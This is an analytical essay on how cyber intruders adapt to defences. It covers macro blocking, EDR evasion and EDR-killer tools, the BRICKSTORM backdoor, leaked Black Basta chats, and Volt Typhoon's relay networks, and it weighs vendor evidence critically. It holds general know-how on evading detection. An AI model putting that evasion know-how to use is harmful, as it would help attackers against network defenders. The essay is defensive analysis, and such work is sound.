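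Intruders who move fast can succeed without being quiet. A crew that can steal the files or encrypt the network within an hour doesn't need to avoid alerts, as long as nobody acts on them in time. The fake browser updates and malicious advertisements that often begin these attacks do look like malware, but Mandiant complains that defenders treat the resulting alerts as minor.

This makes one interpretation of the malware-free figures hard to accept. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told reporters that the 82% suggests more interest in long-term hidden access than in smash-and-grab theft. But CrowdStrike's own breakout times suggest that many criminals still prefer smash and grab, and now do it faster. Kutscher's account fits the data better. He describes a divergence in which criminals aim for immediate impact and espionage groups for extreme persistence. The median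 of 14 days doesn't describe either group very well, because it lies between ransomware attacks that may be over within days and espionage cases that typically last four months.

### Did hardening cause any of this?

CrowdStrike (2026) introduces its findings with the idea that attackers adapt as defences grow stronger, and says they are moving away from heavily monitored systems. That may well be true, but the figures can't establish it because they don't record how well defended the victims were or follow the same groups before and after a defence arrived. Selection or better detection of quiet intrusions could equally explain the rising share.

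Attackers also have reasons to give up malware that have little to do with victims' defences. Advertisements from access brokers, criminals who sell stolen logins, rose by 50% in 2024 in CrowdStrike's data. A crew that can buy a working password has less need to write malware. Organisations have moved their data into cloud services, and attackers have followed. CrowdStrike saw 37% more intrusions in 2025 by attackers who deliberately target the cloud, and valid accounts were involved in 35% of cloud incidents.

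Mandiant's data don't show a simple move to stolen passwords, which were the entry method in 16% of its cases in 2024 but only 9% in 2025. Exploited flaws stayed at about a third. Some of the drop in stolen passwords may come from how Mandiant labels cases, since a criminal who talks a help desk into resetting a password also ends up with a valid account.

The most convincing sign of displacement in these reports is that phishing by email fell while phishing by telephone rose. Phishing emails began 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, when telephone phishing rose to 11%. Kutscher attributes this to attackers switching to phone calls as automated email defences improved. This is plausible, because an email filter can't scan a phone call. But his only evidence is the timing, since Mandiant doesn't compare victims with good and bad filters. It is also unclear whether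 calling is quieter. A caller leaves no malicious file, but has to persuade an employee who may become suspicious and report the call.

Sophos (2025), another security company, comes closer to a real comparison. It separates customers whose networks it was already monitoring from organisations that called it in to deal with an incident, and concludes that the differences between the groups show the value of active monitoring. But companies that pay for monitoring probably differ in other ways, and monitoring may stop an attack before it becomes the kind of crisis that the other group reports. Sophos also found that dwell time fell while abuse of built-in tools rose sharply, so greater use of those tools doesn't necessarily mean later discovery. Unlike CrowdStrike, Sophos has published its 2024 dataset, so outside researchers can check whether the pattern holds for similar victims and attacks.

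## How did intruders respond when endpoint defences improved?

Following what attackers did after each defence arrived is a better test than comparing yearly totals. Microsoft's blocking of macros in 2022 comes closest to a proper experiment, because its date is known and two companies counted what attackers sent. EDR and multi-factor login spread more gradually, so the evidence about them is weaker.

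### Microsoft blocks macros

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. Criminals used to email documents containing malicious macros and persuade recipients to turn the macros on. The email security company Proofpoint (2023) says this was a popular way to spread malware for almost three decades. In October 2021 Microsoft announced it would block an older kind of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 it announced a similar block on the main kind in files from the internet. The changes began to reach users during 2022. Microsoft suspended the second block in early July, then resumed it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

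Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares the attachments that attackers used in October 2021 and June 2022:

| Attachment | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts, combined | Up nearly 175% |
| Disk images (one kind of container) | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |
| Web pages | More than doubled, but still few |

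Container files, such as archives and disk images, hold other files. Microsoft's macro block relied on a label that marks files from the internet, and a document inside a container could reach the user without that label. Other containers held a shortcut or a program that installed malware without using a macro.

Existing groups changed their methods. Of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using disk images, more than half started using them after January 2022, and at least ten groups started using shortcut files from February onward. This suggests that the shift came more from groups adapting than from groups with older methods dropping out.

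Much of the change came early. Proofpoint's count ends in June 2022, before Microsoft suspended and later resumed the main block, so attackers were apparently responding to the announcements and the first stages of the rollout. The early timing also makes it more plausible that other causes contributed, and a single large criminal operation can distort the count. For example, use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the gang behind the Emotet malware was sending more email. In April the gang became less active and began trying other attachments too.

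A second measurement makes coincidence unlikely. IBM X-Force, IBM's security research group, saw 93% less spam with macro documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March. By then Microsoft's block had made the old method mostly unworkable.

How much the attackers lost is less clear. Proofpoint's percentages don't show whether the new attachments made up for the missing ones. The 175% rise in container and shortcut campaigns would have offset the 66% fall in macro campaigns only if there had been about 38 of the former for every 100 of the latter at the start. Both companies also counted what attackers sent, not how many people they infected.

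Attackers used a wider variety of methods but didn't become noticeably quieter. A shortcut or disk image from a stranger is still a foreign file that an email filter can examine. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes a period of rapid experimentation in which no single method replaced macros. Groups with more time and money tested new methods, and others copied them within weeks or months. Constant change makes it harder for defenders to write rules for known attacks, but it also means that attackers keep sending things that look unusual.

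### EDR and the devices that can't run it

Organisations installed EDR over many years, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison. Investigators can still see where attackers choose to work on networks where some machines run EDR and others can't.

The best-documented example is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor whose users stayed hidden for 393 days on average. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes cases Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mostly at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. It attributes the intrusions to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group, and to closely related clusters of activity. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) also attributes the backdoor's use to Chinese state hackers. China denies this and has called the United States a "cyber-bully",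 according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers used Brickworm malware to breach critical US infrastructure*.

In several cases the hackers first put the backdoor on a network appliance, where malware probably captured administrators' passwords. They then used valid administrator accounts to reach the servers that manage an organisation's virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them. EDR can work inside each virtual machine but usually not on the server underneath. At least twice, the hackers copied whole virtual machines that held important credentials, which the security software inside the originals could not detect.

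The hackers only partly lived off the land. They moved around with valid accounts and ordinary administrative functions, but they kept their access with custom malware. If EDR influenced them, it affected where they put the malware more than whether they used any.

A Windows version of BRICKSTORM exists, but Mandiant had not found it in any investigation, which is the clearest sign that the intruders were avoiding EDR. But appliances have other attractions. Many face the internet, and organisations often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. Kutscher adds that some can record the traffic passing through them, so a spy may collect passwords and sensitive data without going deeper into the network. Hackers might well favour these devices even if EDR didn't exist.

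In one case, the hackers evidently knew that someone was looking for them and prepared to wait. After the victim had begun its investigation, they installed another copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal management server, with a timer that kept it from contacting its operators until a date months ahead.

#### How investigators found it

By the time Mandiant arrived, the records of the original break-in had often expired, so it usually couldn't establish how the hackers had got in. In several cases the hackers had also removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. In the cases Mandiant saw, the hackers did not reuse malware files or control addresses across victims, so simple indicators of compromise were nearly useless. The best way to find the malware was to search appliances and backups for characteristic patterns in its code. Bianco describes a similar case, in which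 defenders recognised a tool by the part its makers had left unchanged.

Yoder and colleagues also recommend looking at what the appliances do on the network. An appliance should rarely contact the internet except to reach its manufacturer, and should rarely log in to a Windows machine. Some exceptions are legitimate, such as a VPN appliance looking up user accounts, but there are far fewer than for an administrator's laptop. An intruder who moves to an appliance therefore escapes EDR but has less legitimate activity to hide among. This makes the base-rate problem much milder for appliances, if the organisation knows which ones it has and keeps their logs.

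The known BRICKSTORM intrusions are probably an undercount. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expected that many organisations that searched for the group using this malware would find it had been inside their networks for some time, according to The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*.

#### The hackers who came back

A case published in June 2026 shows what happened after one victim removed the intruders. The Hacker News (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Volexity, which discovered the intrusion in September 2025 on an appliance for synchronising stored files. By then, the hackers had been inside for at least 18 months. Volexity calls the group VerdantBamboo and says it overlaps with UNC5221.

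After the first clean-up, the intruders returned with stolen administrator credentials and used them to log in to the victim's firewall. They gave themselves VPN access, connected to other systems and installed two more malware programs on a storage device. Further investigation showed that they had also broken into the company that managed the victim's IT and put BRICKSTORM on that company's firewall. Volexity believes this was how they had first reached the victim.

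The clean-up failed because the hackers had other ways in after the defender took back one machine, a possibility that basic FlipIt leaves out. But returning required far more activity than their earlier occasional visits. They had to change a firewall's settings and install new malware at a victim that already knew about them.

Google Cloud reports that the group also replaced BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor on a Dell backup appliance in September 2025, the same month Yoder and colleagues published their findings. The hackers may have been reacting to publicity or to an investigation, but an upgrade they had already planned would look the same.

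### Multi-factor login and the people who can reset it

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone, which makes a stolen password much less useful on its own. Attackers responded partly by stealing session tokens, which a website gives the browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies the token may be able to continue the session. Similar tokens let one online service act inside another, and some remain valid for a long time.

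Kutscher describes criminals who break into a software provider, steal its keys and tokens, and use them to enter its customers' accounts. These intrusions are very stealthy because no one at the customer has to open a malicious file or answer a suspicious call, and the activity appears to come from a supplier the customer has already approved.

Other attackers ask a person to remove a defence for them. Kutscher says that UNC3944, a criminal group, targets IT help desks to get past multi-factor login. Software has little to detect in these calls, as in other telephone phishing, but the person who answers may report them.

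Multi-factor login thus encouraged at least two responses, and only token theft is clearly stealthier. It is hard to establish how common these responses are. *In 2024, threat actors prioritized stealth, simplicity, and efficiency*, from Cisco Talos, reports that identity-based attacks made up 60% of the cases that Cisco's security researchers responded to in 2024. But that category includes ordinary stolen passwords, and the figure comes without an earlier year for comparison.

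Kutscher credits better email filters for the rise in telephone phishing, but multi-factor login may also have contributed, because the calls help criminals get around it. Proofpoint saw both telephone scams and methods of defeating multi-factor login spread among criminals in 2022, the year Microsoft blocked macros. Email filters, multi-factor login and macro blocking all made the usual route by email or password less profitable at about the same time. The data can't show how much each contributed.

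State hackers face similar checks on logins. In the VerdantBamboo case, the intruders used stolen credentials to access the victim's Microsoft 365 accounts and routed their connections through the compromised storage appliance. Volexity thinks they did this to blend in with normal traffic and get past rules on where users may log in from. A login check that trusts the organisation's own network gives intruders a reason to get inside that network first.

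### Criminals who try to switch EDR off

Many ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, respond to EDR by attacking it. ESET's *EDR killers explained* (March 2026) counts almost 90 tools that criminals were actively using to disable security software, and reports that practically every ransomware gang, large or small, used such tools. ESET sells security software, and its count covers tools that its own products and investigators have detected, so there may be others.

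According to ESET, it is simpler for ransomware gangs to disable endpoint protection with a separate tool just before encrypting files than to disguise the encryption. Encryption changes a huge number of files in a short time, which is hard to hide from software watching the machine. Gangs also produce new versions of their encryption programs frequently and would have to disguise each one. With a separate tool, they need only a short, reliable period without protection in which to finish.

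The tools are also cheap. Criminals adapt published examples or buy finished products, whose disclosed prices range from hundreds to thousands of dollars. ESET strongly suspects that AI helped write some of the newer tools. Affiliates, who rent a gang's ransomware and carry out the break-ins, usually have to find their own tools. In March 2026 ESET knew of only one gang that had built such a tool for its affiliates, and that gang had already shut down. By June, ESET (2026) had found another gang, Gentlemen, that supplied its affiliates with a set of them.

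#### How often it works

Cisco Talos's accounts of its 2024 cases seem to conflict. In a summary on ransomware, Cisco Talos (2025) wrote that attackers tried to disable security products in most cases, "almost always succeeding". In its full annual review, Cisco Talos (2025) wrote that they succeeded nearly 50% of the time, and in its announcement of the review, it wrote that they succeeded in 48% of their attacks.

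The statements may be compatible if the 48% is a share of all attacks, including those in which the attackers didn't try. If they tried in 52% of attacks and succeeded in 48%, then 92% of their attempts worked, which is close to "almost always". If they tried in 80%, only 60% of attempts worked. The summary and the annual review say only that attackers tried in "most" attacks, so the success rate per attempt could be anywhere from just under half to nearly all.

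Even the lower figure is high for a safeguard that organisations rely on heavily. But it covers only organisations that needed outside help, and a company whose EDR stopped the attack early would be less likely to ask for it. Talos also described the products as poorly configured. The attackers' success rate is probably lower against well-configured products, or across all attempts.

The figures also don't separate noticed shutdowns from unnoticed ones. A security program that suddenly stops reporting is suspicious in itself, and the defender may still have time to isolate the machine. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again* asks defenders whether their EDR can detect and report when its own software is disabled, which suggests they shouldn't take this for granted.

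Some attackers accept a lot of noise. ESET says a gang called Warlock routinely brings several of these tools to an intrusion, and in recent operations has sometimes brought dozens, trying them until one works. The first claim about hardening predicts this noisy response. But gangs do avoid some noise. ESET rarely sees them use one approach that requires restarting the computer, because a restart is conspicuous and may go wrong.

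#### Quiet until the end

Other attackers move faster, as the shrinking breakout times show, but it is hard to attribute much of this to EDR. Part of the speed comes from using access that another intruder has already gained. An earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, double the share in 2024. ESET's account of the short, reliable window is better evidence of EDR's effect because it links the attackers' hurry to the software they are trying to evade, but it explains only the final stage of an attack.

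Before that stage, the same criminals can be fairly quiet. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* argues that ransomware is no longer "smash-and-grab". Attackers' three most used tools were remote desktop, PowerShell and PsExec, which administrators also use, and they used valid accounts at nearly every stage. Talos concludes that the attackers deliberately imitate everyday activity, but its figures don't prove intent, since an intruder might choose these tools just because they are convenient.

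Talos's description fits with ESET's. A gang can spend hours or days looking like an administrator, then disable the EDR and encrypt everything within a few minutes. A defender who waits for that second stage will usually be too late. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups also targeted backups, login systems and the servers that manage virtual machines, so victims who reacted late had less chance of recovering.

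### What Black Basta's members told each other

Most claims about attackers' motives come from defenders who infer them from behaviour. The leaked chats of Black Basta, a ransomware group that reportedly extorted more than $100 million, are a rare exception. On 11 February 2025 an unknown person released about 200,000 of the group's messages, written between September 2023 and September 2024.

The leaker claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* found no evidence of such attacks in the messages. An analyst at another security company, Intel 471, could not confirm them either, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*. Several experts thought the leaker had inside knowledge or was a member. The messages are therefore probably genuine, but somebody with a grievance may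 have decided which ones to release.

Supporters of the stealth argument most like to cite the group's leader, known as "gg", whom Bitdefender quotes as writing, "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected". He added that the group never put its own tools on victims' machines. He stated the motive for living off the land directly, but Bitdefender gives neither the date nor the surrounding conversation, and it uses the quotation to promote its own product.

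The second half of the boast wasn't true of the group's work in general. Trellix found that Black Basta rented several kinds of malware and had spent two years developing its own program for controlling victims' computers, with an emphasis on stealth. Perhaps gg was describing one stage of an attack or a rule that his staff didn't always follow.

*Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) provides more context, including dates and the original Russian. In April 2024, a colleague who was buying security products to test asked gg which ones he wanted. He named CrowdStrike's EDR and called it the worst of them, complaining that it lets an intruder work without interruption while it "draws a map behind you", then removes everything at once. An intruder facing such a product therefore can't take the lack of a visible reaction as a sign that he is undetected.

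He then said that on networks with this product the group now encrypted only the virtualisation servers. This is better evidence of displacement than anything in the BRICKSTORM case, because the attacker names the defence and describes his response. The group changed targets partly for stealth, although encrypting a company's main servers is easy to notice, and partly because the EDR was blocking its work. He complained that computers with the product restarted when the group ran its ransomware on them, and his colleague guessed that this was a protection against encryption.

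#### How the group adapted

In another message, from November 2023, a member of the group complained that he could no longer run Mimikatz, the password-stealing program that Volt Typhoon also used, because of EDR. An older way around the EDR had stopped working, and he thought he would have to develop something more advanced. The defence had therefore forced at least one attacker to consider a harder method that would take more resources.

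Easier changes took much less time. In May 2024 a member reported that CrowdStrike's product had detected one of their files, and within 41 minutes a developer replied that he was remaking it. According to Trellix, gg told a programmer to use ChatGPT to rewrite detected malware in a different programming language. Both examples fit Bianco's ranking.

The group also studied the defenders. One member stayed up half the night reading about monitoring systems and wanted to install leading products in the group's own laboratory. He admitted that a real company's network would be hard to imitate, but said it was worse to be a "blind kitten". The stealth argument depends on attackers learning about defences in this way, and this group did so before it met the defences at a particular victim.

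The intruders prepared carefully but still made ordinary mistakes. According to Trellix, one member accidentally logged in to a computer while an employee was using it, and the employee noticed. The intruder had ChatGPT write a message saying that this was a professional network check and there was nothing to worry about. EDR played no part in the discovery, and the outcome depended on whether the employee believed the message.

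The chats cover one group and one year, and gang members may exaggerate to impress each other. The chats show that some experienced criminals knew about particular defences and changed their plans because of them, but not how common this was.

### Who went quiet and who went loud

The attackers' aims explain much of the difference. A ransomware gang only has to stay hidden until it is ready to demand payment, so disabling the EDR at the last moment makes sense even if it raises an alarm. The BRICKSTORM hackers were spies who wanted to read email and steal documents for as long as possible, and an alarm could have stopped them from collecting any more.

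The longer intruders need to stay hidden, the lower their daily risk of discovery must be. Suppose a ransomware crew needs three days and has a 10% chance of discovery on each. If the days are independent, its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.9³, or 73%. For a spy to have the same chance over 393 days, the daily risk would have to be about 0.08%, more than 100 times lower. A method with the crew's daily risk would almost certainly expose the spy. The spy therefore has much more reason to learn how an unfamiliar appliance works, or to leave a backdoor silent for months.

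Skill widens an attacker's choices, but it is a poorer guide to who will be quiet. Volexity credits VerdantBamboo with good knowledge of specialised appliances, which most criminals would struggle to match. Warlock is also skilled and has exploited weaknesses for which ESET knows of no published example, yet it still tries one tool after another until something works. Black Basta had its own developers and used its knowledge partly to find machines it could encrypt without interference. An unskilled affiliate can buy a tool for disabling EDR, or steal a token and look like a normal user.

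The macro senders, by contrast, had little need for stealth because they emailed many potential victims and could succeed even if most of the emails were blocked. When Microsoft blocked one delivery method, they tried many others and kept using the ones that worked.

These aims and time limits tend to occur together, so we can't tell from a handful of cases how much each matters separately. An attacker can also change its behaviour when its position changes, as VerdantBamboo did after the victim removed it.

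## What did Volt Typhoon do after its relay network was taken down?

Defenders can also act outside the victim's network, against the hijacked devices that intruders connect through. The FBI did this to Volt Typhoon in December 2023. The record of what the group used afterwards is unusually detailed, though most of it comes from one American telecoms firm, Lumen.

### Why the source address matters

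An intruder with a valid account has the right username and can choose when to log in, so the source address is the part of the login record most likely to look wrong. A California utility whose staff all live nearby can block logins from abroad, or at least set up alerts for them.

A relay network defeats this check. The intruder's traffic passes through a server and then a series of hijacked devices, so the victim sees only the address of the last one. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with agencies from nine other countries, notes that the last device is usually in the same region as the target. It can even be in the same city, according to Lumen's *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall*. If it is a home router, the connection looks like that of an employee working from home.

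A disguised login may still stand out if it comes at an odd hour. *Reputation Radar #18* (Reput.io, 2026) reports that Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, saw Volt Typhoon's operators working Monday to Friday between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. Chinese time. Those hours run from early evening to early morning in California, but they cover most of the working day in Guam, where the timing of a login would be much less suspicious.

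### KV-botnet and the attempt to save it

Lumen exposed KV-botnet on 13 December 2023. The network had been active since at least February 2022 and had two main parts. The JDY cluster averaged 800 hijacked devices a month and scanned the internet, probably to find targets. The KV cluster usually had fewer than 100 devices, and its operators seemed to reserve it for manual operations against more valuable targets. Between July 2022 and February 2023, some of its devices relayed traffic for networks that Volt Typhoon had broken into. Lumen believed that only Chinese state-sponsored organisations used KV-botnet, and that Volt Typhoon also had other relay networks.

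Most of the KV cluster's devices were routers and firewalls that no longer received security updates. They belonged to households and small businesses that were unlikely to look for an intruder. The malware ran only in memory, so it left investigators little to find, but restarting a device removed it.

The first FBI warrant was dated 6 December 2023. Lumen's follow-up report, *KV-botnet*, assumes that the FBI then began sending the infected devices commands that removed the malware and strengthened their protection. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024.

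The operators apparently noticed the takedown at once. They worked for eight hours without a break on 8 December, for nearly ten hours the next day, and for another hour on 11 December. In that time they contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. They had infected just over 100 devices in an average month. About a fifth of the 3,045 were in contact with the operators' server on more than one day, and Lumen treats that share as the reinfection rate.

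The group's first response was therefore noisy, as the first claim about hardening predicts. It also failed, at least for the KV cluster. Lumen had stopped carrying traffic to the botnet's servers in December. It blocked traffic to their replacements in January and saw no more new servers that month.

The JDY cluster shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650 but survived. ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back* reports a claim by the security company SecurityScorecard that the botnet was running in September 2024, using a cluster called JDYFJ. Lumen had first seen a digital certificate with that name on JDY servers in November 2023. SecurityScorecard was therefore probably describing the JDY scanning network, which had never completely gone.

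### Silent Train

Lumen's *Silent Train* (28 October 2026) describes the system of the same name that Volt Typhoon had come to use for its most sensitive intrusions. The operators hijack devices when they need them, connect through them to a chosen target, then remove their tools and use different devices the next time.

In Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026), Michael Horka, who led Lumen's research, said the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged roughly four hours. *Reputation Radar #18* reports that many sessions lasted less than ten minutes, so others must have been much longer than the average.

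The operators routed traffic through a chain of devices that began with a rented server outside the United States, continued through hijacked devices in other countries and ended with a device inside the United States, which in later operations was usually a home router. They used each type of device only at a particular position in the chain. They added about one new type a quarter, trying it outside the United States first.

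*Silent Train*, a journalist's article on Lumen's findings (Zetter, 2026), reports that the operators used each chain of devices only once, to enter one target. But they later added company appliances to the chains and kept those appliances for one to three months.

Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms providers, defence contractors, government bodies, universities with military links, and water, energy and transport operators. Activity was heaviest in Hawaii, California and Texas. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say Energy Department facilities were also affected. Horka told Zetter that the hackers had copied documents about military operations, as well as credentials for long-term access. He thinks they were both spying and pre-positioning, which would reconcile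 Secureworks' early view of the group with that of the Five Eyes agencies.

#### Starting at the centre

The warnings led to investigations that uncovered four confirmed zero-day campaigns and a likely fifth. The confirmed campaigns targeted Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator, and the likely one targeted Quest KACE. Organisations use these products to manage many computers or network connections from one place.

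*Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) explains why central management systems attract intruders. An intruder normally has to move through a network, identifying administrators and finding important machines, and each step can be detected. A central management system already has that information and control, so the hackers didn't need lateral movement and left less evidence. In the invented example of a quiet route with a 1% risk of detection per step, cutting the route from 25 steps to 5 would lower the total risk from 22% to about 5%.

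Once inside, the hackers lived off the land by using the products' own functions for controlling endpoints and transferring files, which are unusually powerful built-in tools. They also stole credentials, planted web shells that ran only in memory and, in several cases, erased or altered logs. The intrusions at Volt Typhoon's earlier victims had likewise combined legitimate functions with some code brought in from outside.

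### Did the takedown make the group quieter?

The headline of DiMolfetta's article has Volt Typhoon building the new network "following US crackdown". The dates don't support that order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies identify Volt Typhoon; KV-botnet's operators pause until August |
| 14 November 2023 | The operators begin moving the JDY cluster to new servers |
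| November 2023 | Lumen first sees consistent Silent Train activity |
| 5 December 2023 | A backup server for the KV cluster begins work |
| 6 December 2023 | Date of the first FBI warrant |
| 8–11 December 2023 | The operators try to reinfect lost devices |
| 8–12 January 2024 | Lumen blocks the replacement servers |
| 31 January 2024 | The Justice Department announces the removal |
| After early 2024 | Volt Typhoon relies more on Silent Train |

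Lumen says that Volt Typhoon had already begun developing Silent Train when the authorities disrupted KV-botnet, so the takedown can't explain why the new system exists. Even the backup server started running the day before the warrant's date. The operators seem to have replaced parts of their network routinely, as they had also changed a server on 21 May 2023, three days before Volt Typhoon became publicly known.

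The takedown is a better explanation for the growth in Silent Train's use. Lumen saw activity increase after the "second disruption" of KV-botnet, and Kapko also places the heavier use after the disruption in early 2024. With the KV cluster gone, its work had to stop or go through something else. This displacement would have moved operations to a quieter system even if nobody in the group had learned anything about stealth. Lumen may also have counted more activity partly because it had only just discovered Silent Train and was probably getting better at recognising it.

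An earlier defensive action, the public disclosure of May 2023, fits the timing better. KV-botnet's operators went quiet afterward, and Silent Train appeared about six months later, as one would expect if Secureworks was right that exposure made Chinese groups more careful. But Silent Train may have been in use before Lumen first saw it, and the group may have been planning it before being publicly named.

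A group with several zero-days in important products also had reason to use a fresh chain of relays each time, even if the FBI had never disrupted KV-botnet. A zero-day is most valuable while the vendor doesn't know about it. If the hackers reused relays, an investigator who found one victim could search for other organisations that had received connections from the same addresses, and might discover the flaw sooner. No public evidence shows how the operators weighed these motives.

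Silent Train also continued several of the group's earlier practices. KV-botnet's operators already kept their malware in memory, infected devices by hand in windows of about an hour, and used relays close to their targets. The clearest change was that connections became shorter. In 2023, a hijacked router in Cameroon stayed connected to a European energy company's servers for more than three months, according to Lumen, whereas Silent Train sessions averaged four hours. The group later partly reversed this change by using company appliances for months at a time.

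The takedown probably sped up a change already under way. It is unclear by how much, because Volt Typhoon might have abandoned KV-botnet anyway once Silent Train worked well.

### The view from the backbone

Silent Train was quieter, but Lumen still followed it for three years. Lumen operates part of the internet's backbone, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks, so it can see which devices exchange traffic across many victims. An intruder can erase the logs on a victim's server and on a hijacked router, but not Lumen's records of the traffic between them.

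The group's discipline may even have helped the researchers, because the order of device types stayed much the same while individual devices changed constantly. Recognising that order resembles the top of Bianco's pyramid, where a defender identifies a way of working instead of an address. Lists of bad addresses help little here. *Reputation Radar #18*, whose publisher sells address-reputation data, admits that no such service will reliably catch a home router during the few minutes it spends as a relay.

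Lumen's warnings mattered because they led investigators to the zero-days. A warning that arrives the next day is too late to interrupt a four-hour session, but the victim can still change the stolen passwords, and the vendor can fix the flaw for every other customer.

Horka told Kapko that Lumen's findings are not a complete census, and Lumen would miss any chain whose traffic never crossed its network. The hundreds of notified victims could be most of the total or a small part of it.

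Lumen published its account of KV-botnet within a week of the first FBI warrant but waited almost three years to describe Silent Train. In the meantime, it warned victims privately and, in its own words, "quietly disrupted" the system. Keeping quiet may have helped its researchers continue watching. Lumen had earlier lost track of another cluster of hijacked routers and thought public exposure was the likely cause.

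#### What the discipline cost

Horka told Kapko that the group had devoted "considerable effort" just to making its operations hard to discover and trace. The operations involved more than 27 classes of device and software. The group had to find ways into new kinds of device, test them and clean up after each session, and the people doing this work couldn't spend those hours breaking into targets.

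But nobody outside the group can measure that effort, and most of the work may come before an operation begins. Once the operators know how to hijack a type of router, they can build a chain in two minutes. The effort required clearly didn't make them stop. Horka also thinks Silent Train is fundamentally difficult to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". The authorities could remove KV-botnet's malware from a known set of devices, but a list of Silent Train's devices would be out of date within hours.

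#### How far to trust Lumen

Most of this account depends on Lumen, which sells security services and added its findings about KV-botnet to the data those services use. In a December 2023 press release, Lumen (2023) announced that it had "discovered and stopped" the botnet. But the operators had spent the previous days trying to rebuild it, and Silent Train was already in use. Lumen's evidence about traffic deserves more weight than its claims of success.

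Cisco, whose product was among the targets, provides some support for Lumen's account. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon’s ‘Silent Train’ Network* that researchers at Cisco Talos linked key-stealing malware on the Cisco management system to infrastructure that overlaps with Silent Train. According to Zorz, they track the hackers under a separate name, UAT-11473, and say the overlap is considerable. This makes it less likely that Lumen was mistaken about the pattern, but it doesn't prove that UAT-11473 and Volt Typhoon are the same people, because Chinese groups sometimes share relays.

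### Other Chinese relay networks

Sharing of this kind is the main subject of the NCSC advisory, published on 23 April 2026 (AA26-113A in the American series). It describes a "major shift" over the past few years in how hackers linked to China operate. They used to obtain their own servers for each purpose. The NCSC believes most of them now use large networks of hijacked devices provided by somebody else, and one network may serve several groups. The agencies say these networks are cheap, low-risk and easy to deny. They also warn that fixed lists of malicious addresses work less well when several groups could each connect from any of hundreds of thousands of devices.

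The advisory cites Volt Typhoon's use of KV-botnet as an example. Silent Train fits the pattern less well. It uses the same kinds of device, but Lumen contrasts it with ordinary relay networks because the operators assembled it on demand for carefully selected targets. While other groups were moving to large shared networks, Volt Typhoon was putting its most sensitive work on small, short-lived chains. The NCSC also gives several reasons why relay networks change, including legal and defensive action, routine software updates and the discovery of new flaws.

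On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said the platforms were created and run by QTFY, a state-sponsored group whose members worked for a company in Nanjing. QTFY's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the platforms' main users were China's Ministry of State Security and its army.

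Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) calls the supplier a "quartermaster". The supplier found and profiled targets, then gave its customers routes through a relay network so they didn't have to build their own.

These platforms belong to the wider shift, but Volt Typhoon did not replace KV-botnet with them. Greig lists the Volt Typhoon takedown as a separate, earlier case, and Lumen contrasts the Nanjing network with Silent Train. The seizures came nearly three years after Silent Train first appeared, so they can't have prompted it.

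The August case shows why takedowns may favour quieter systems even if no attacker learns from them. According to Greig, QScan and QTRouter had the seized domains written into their code and needed them for essential tasks, so both stopped working. Lumen argues that removing one shared supplier weakens many campaigns at once. Silent Train has no comparable weak point. If the authorities keep removing networks with a central weak point, dispersed networks like Silent Train will make up more of those that remain.

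But a takedown doesn't always push a network's users toward stealth. In 2024 the FBI disrupted Raptor Train, a network of more than 200,000 devices controlled by a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. In an October 2026 advisory, the FBI and its partners reported that hackers the company supports were combining large botnets with automated scanning, a noisy method. Some of that activity may predate the takedown, since all the software flaws in the advisory date from 2023 or earlier. These hackers were also mainly stealing data from organisations around the world, so they may have had less to lose from discovery than a group saving its access for a war.

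## Which defences work against intruders who use legitimate tools?

The 2024 guide by CISA and its partners recommends combining many defences, because the agencies expect them to work best together. Some defences stop intruders from getting further through stealthy methods, such as using a stolen login or a built-in tool. Others don't block these methods but make their use visible.

| Measure | What it closes | What it exposes |
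|---|---|---|
| Allowing only approved programs and uses | Unapproved tools, and approved tools in the wrong hands | Attempts to use them |
| Phishing-resistant login | Entry with a stolen password | Little |
| Separate, limited administrator accounts | Most uses of a stolen administrator login | Administrator logins in the wrong place |
| Network segmentation | Paths from one part of the network to another | Blocked connections |
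| Logs the intruder cannot alter | Nothing | Actions the intruder would have erased |
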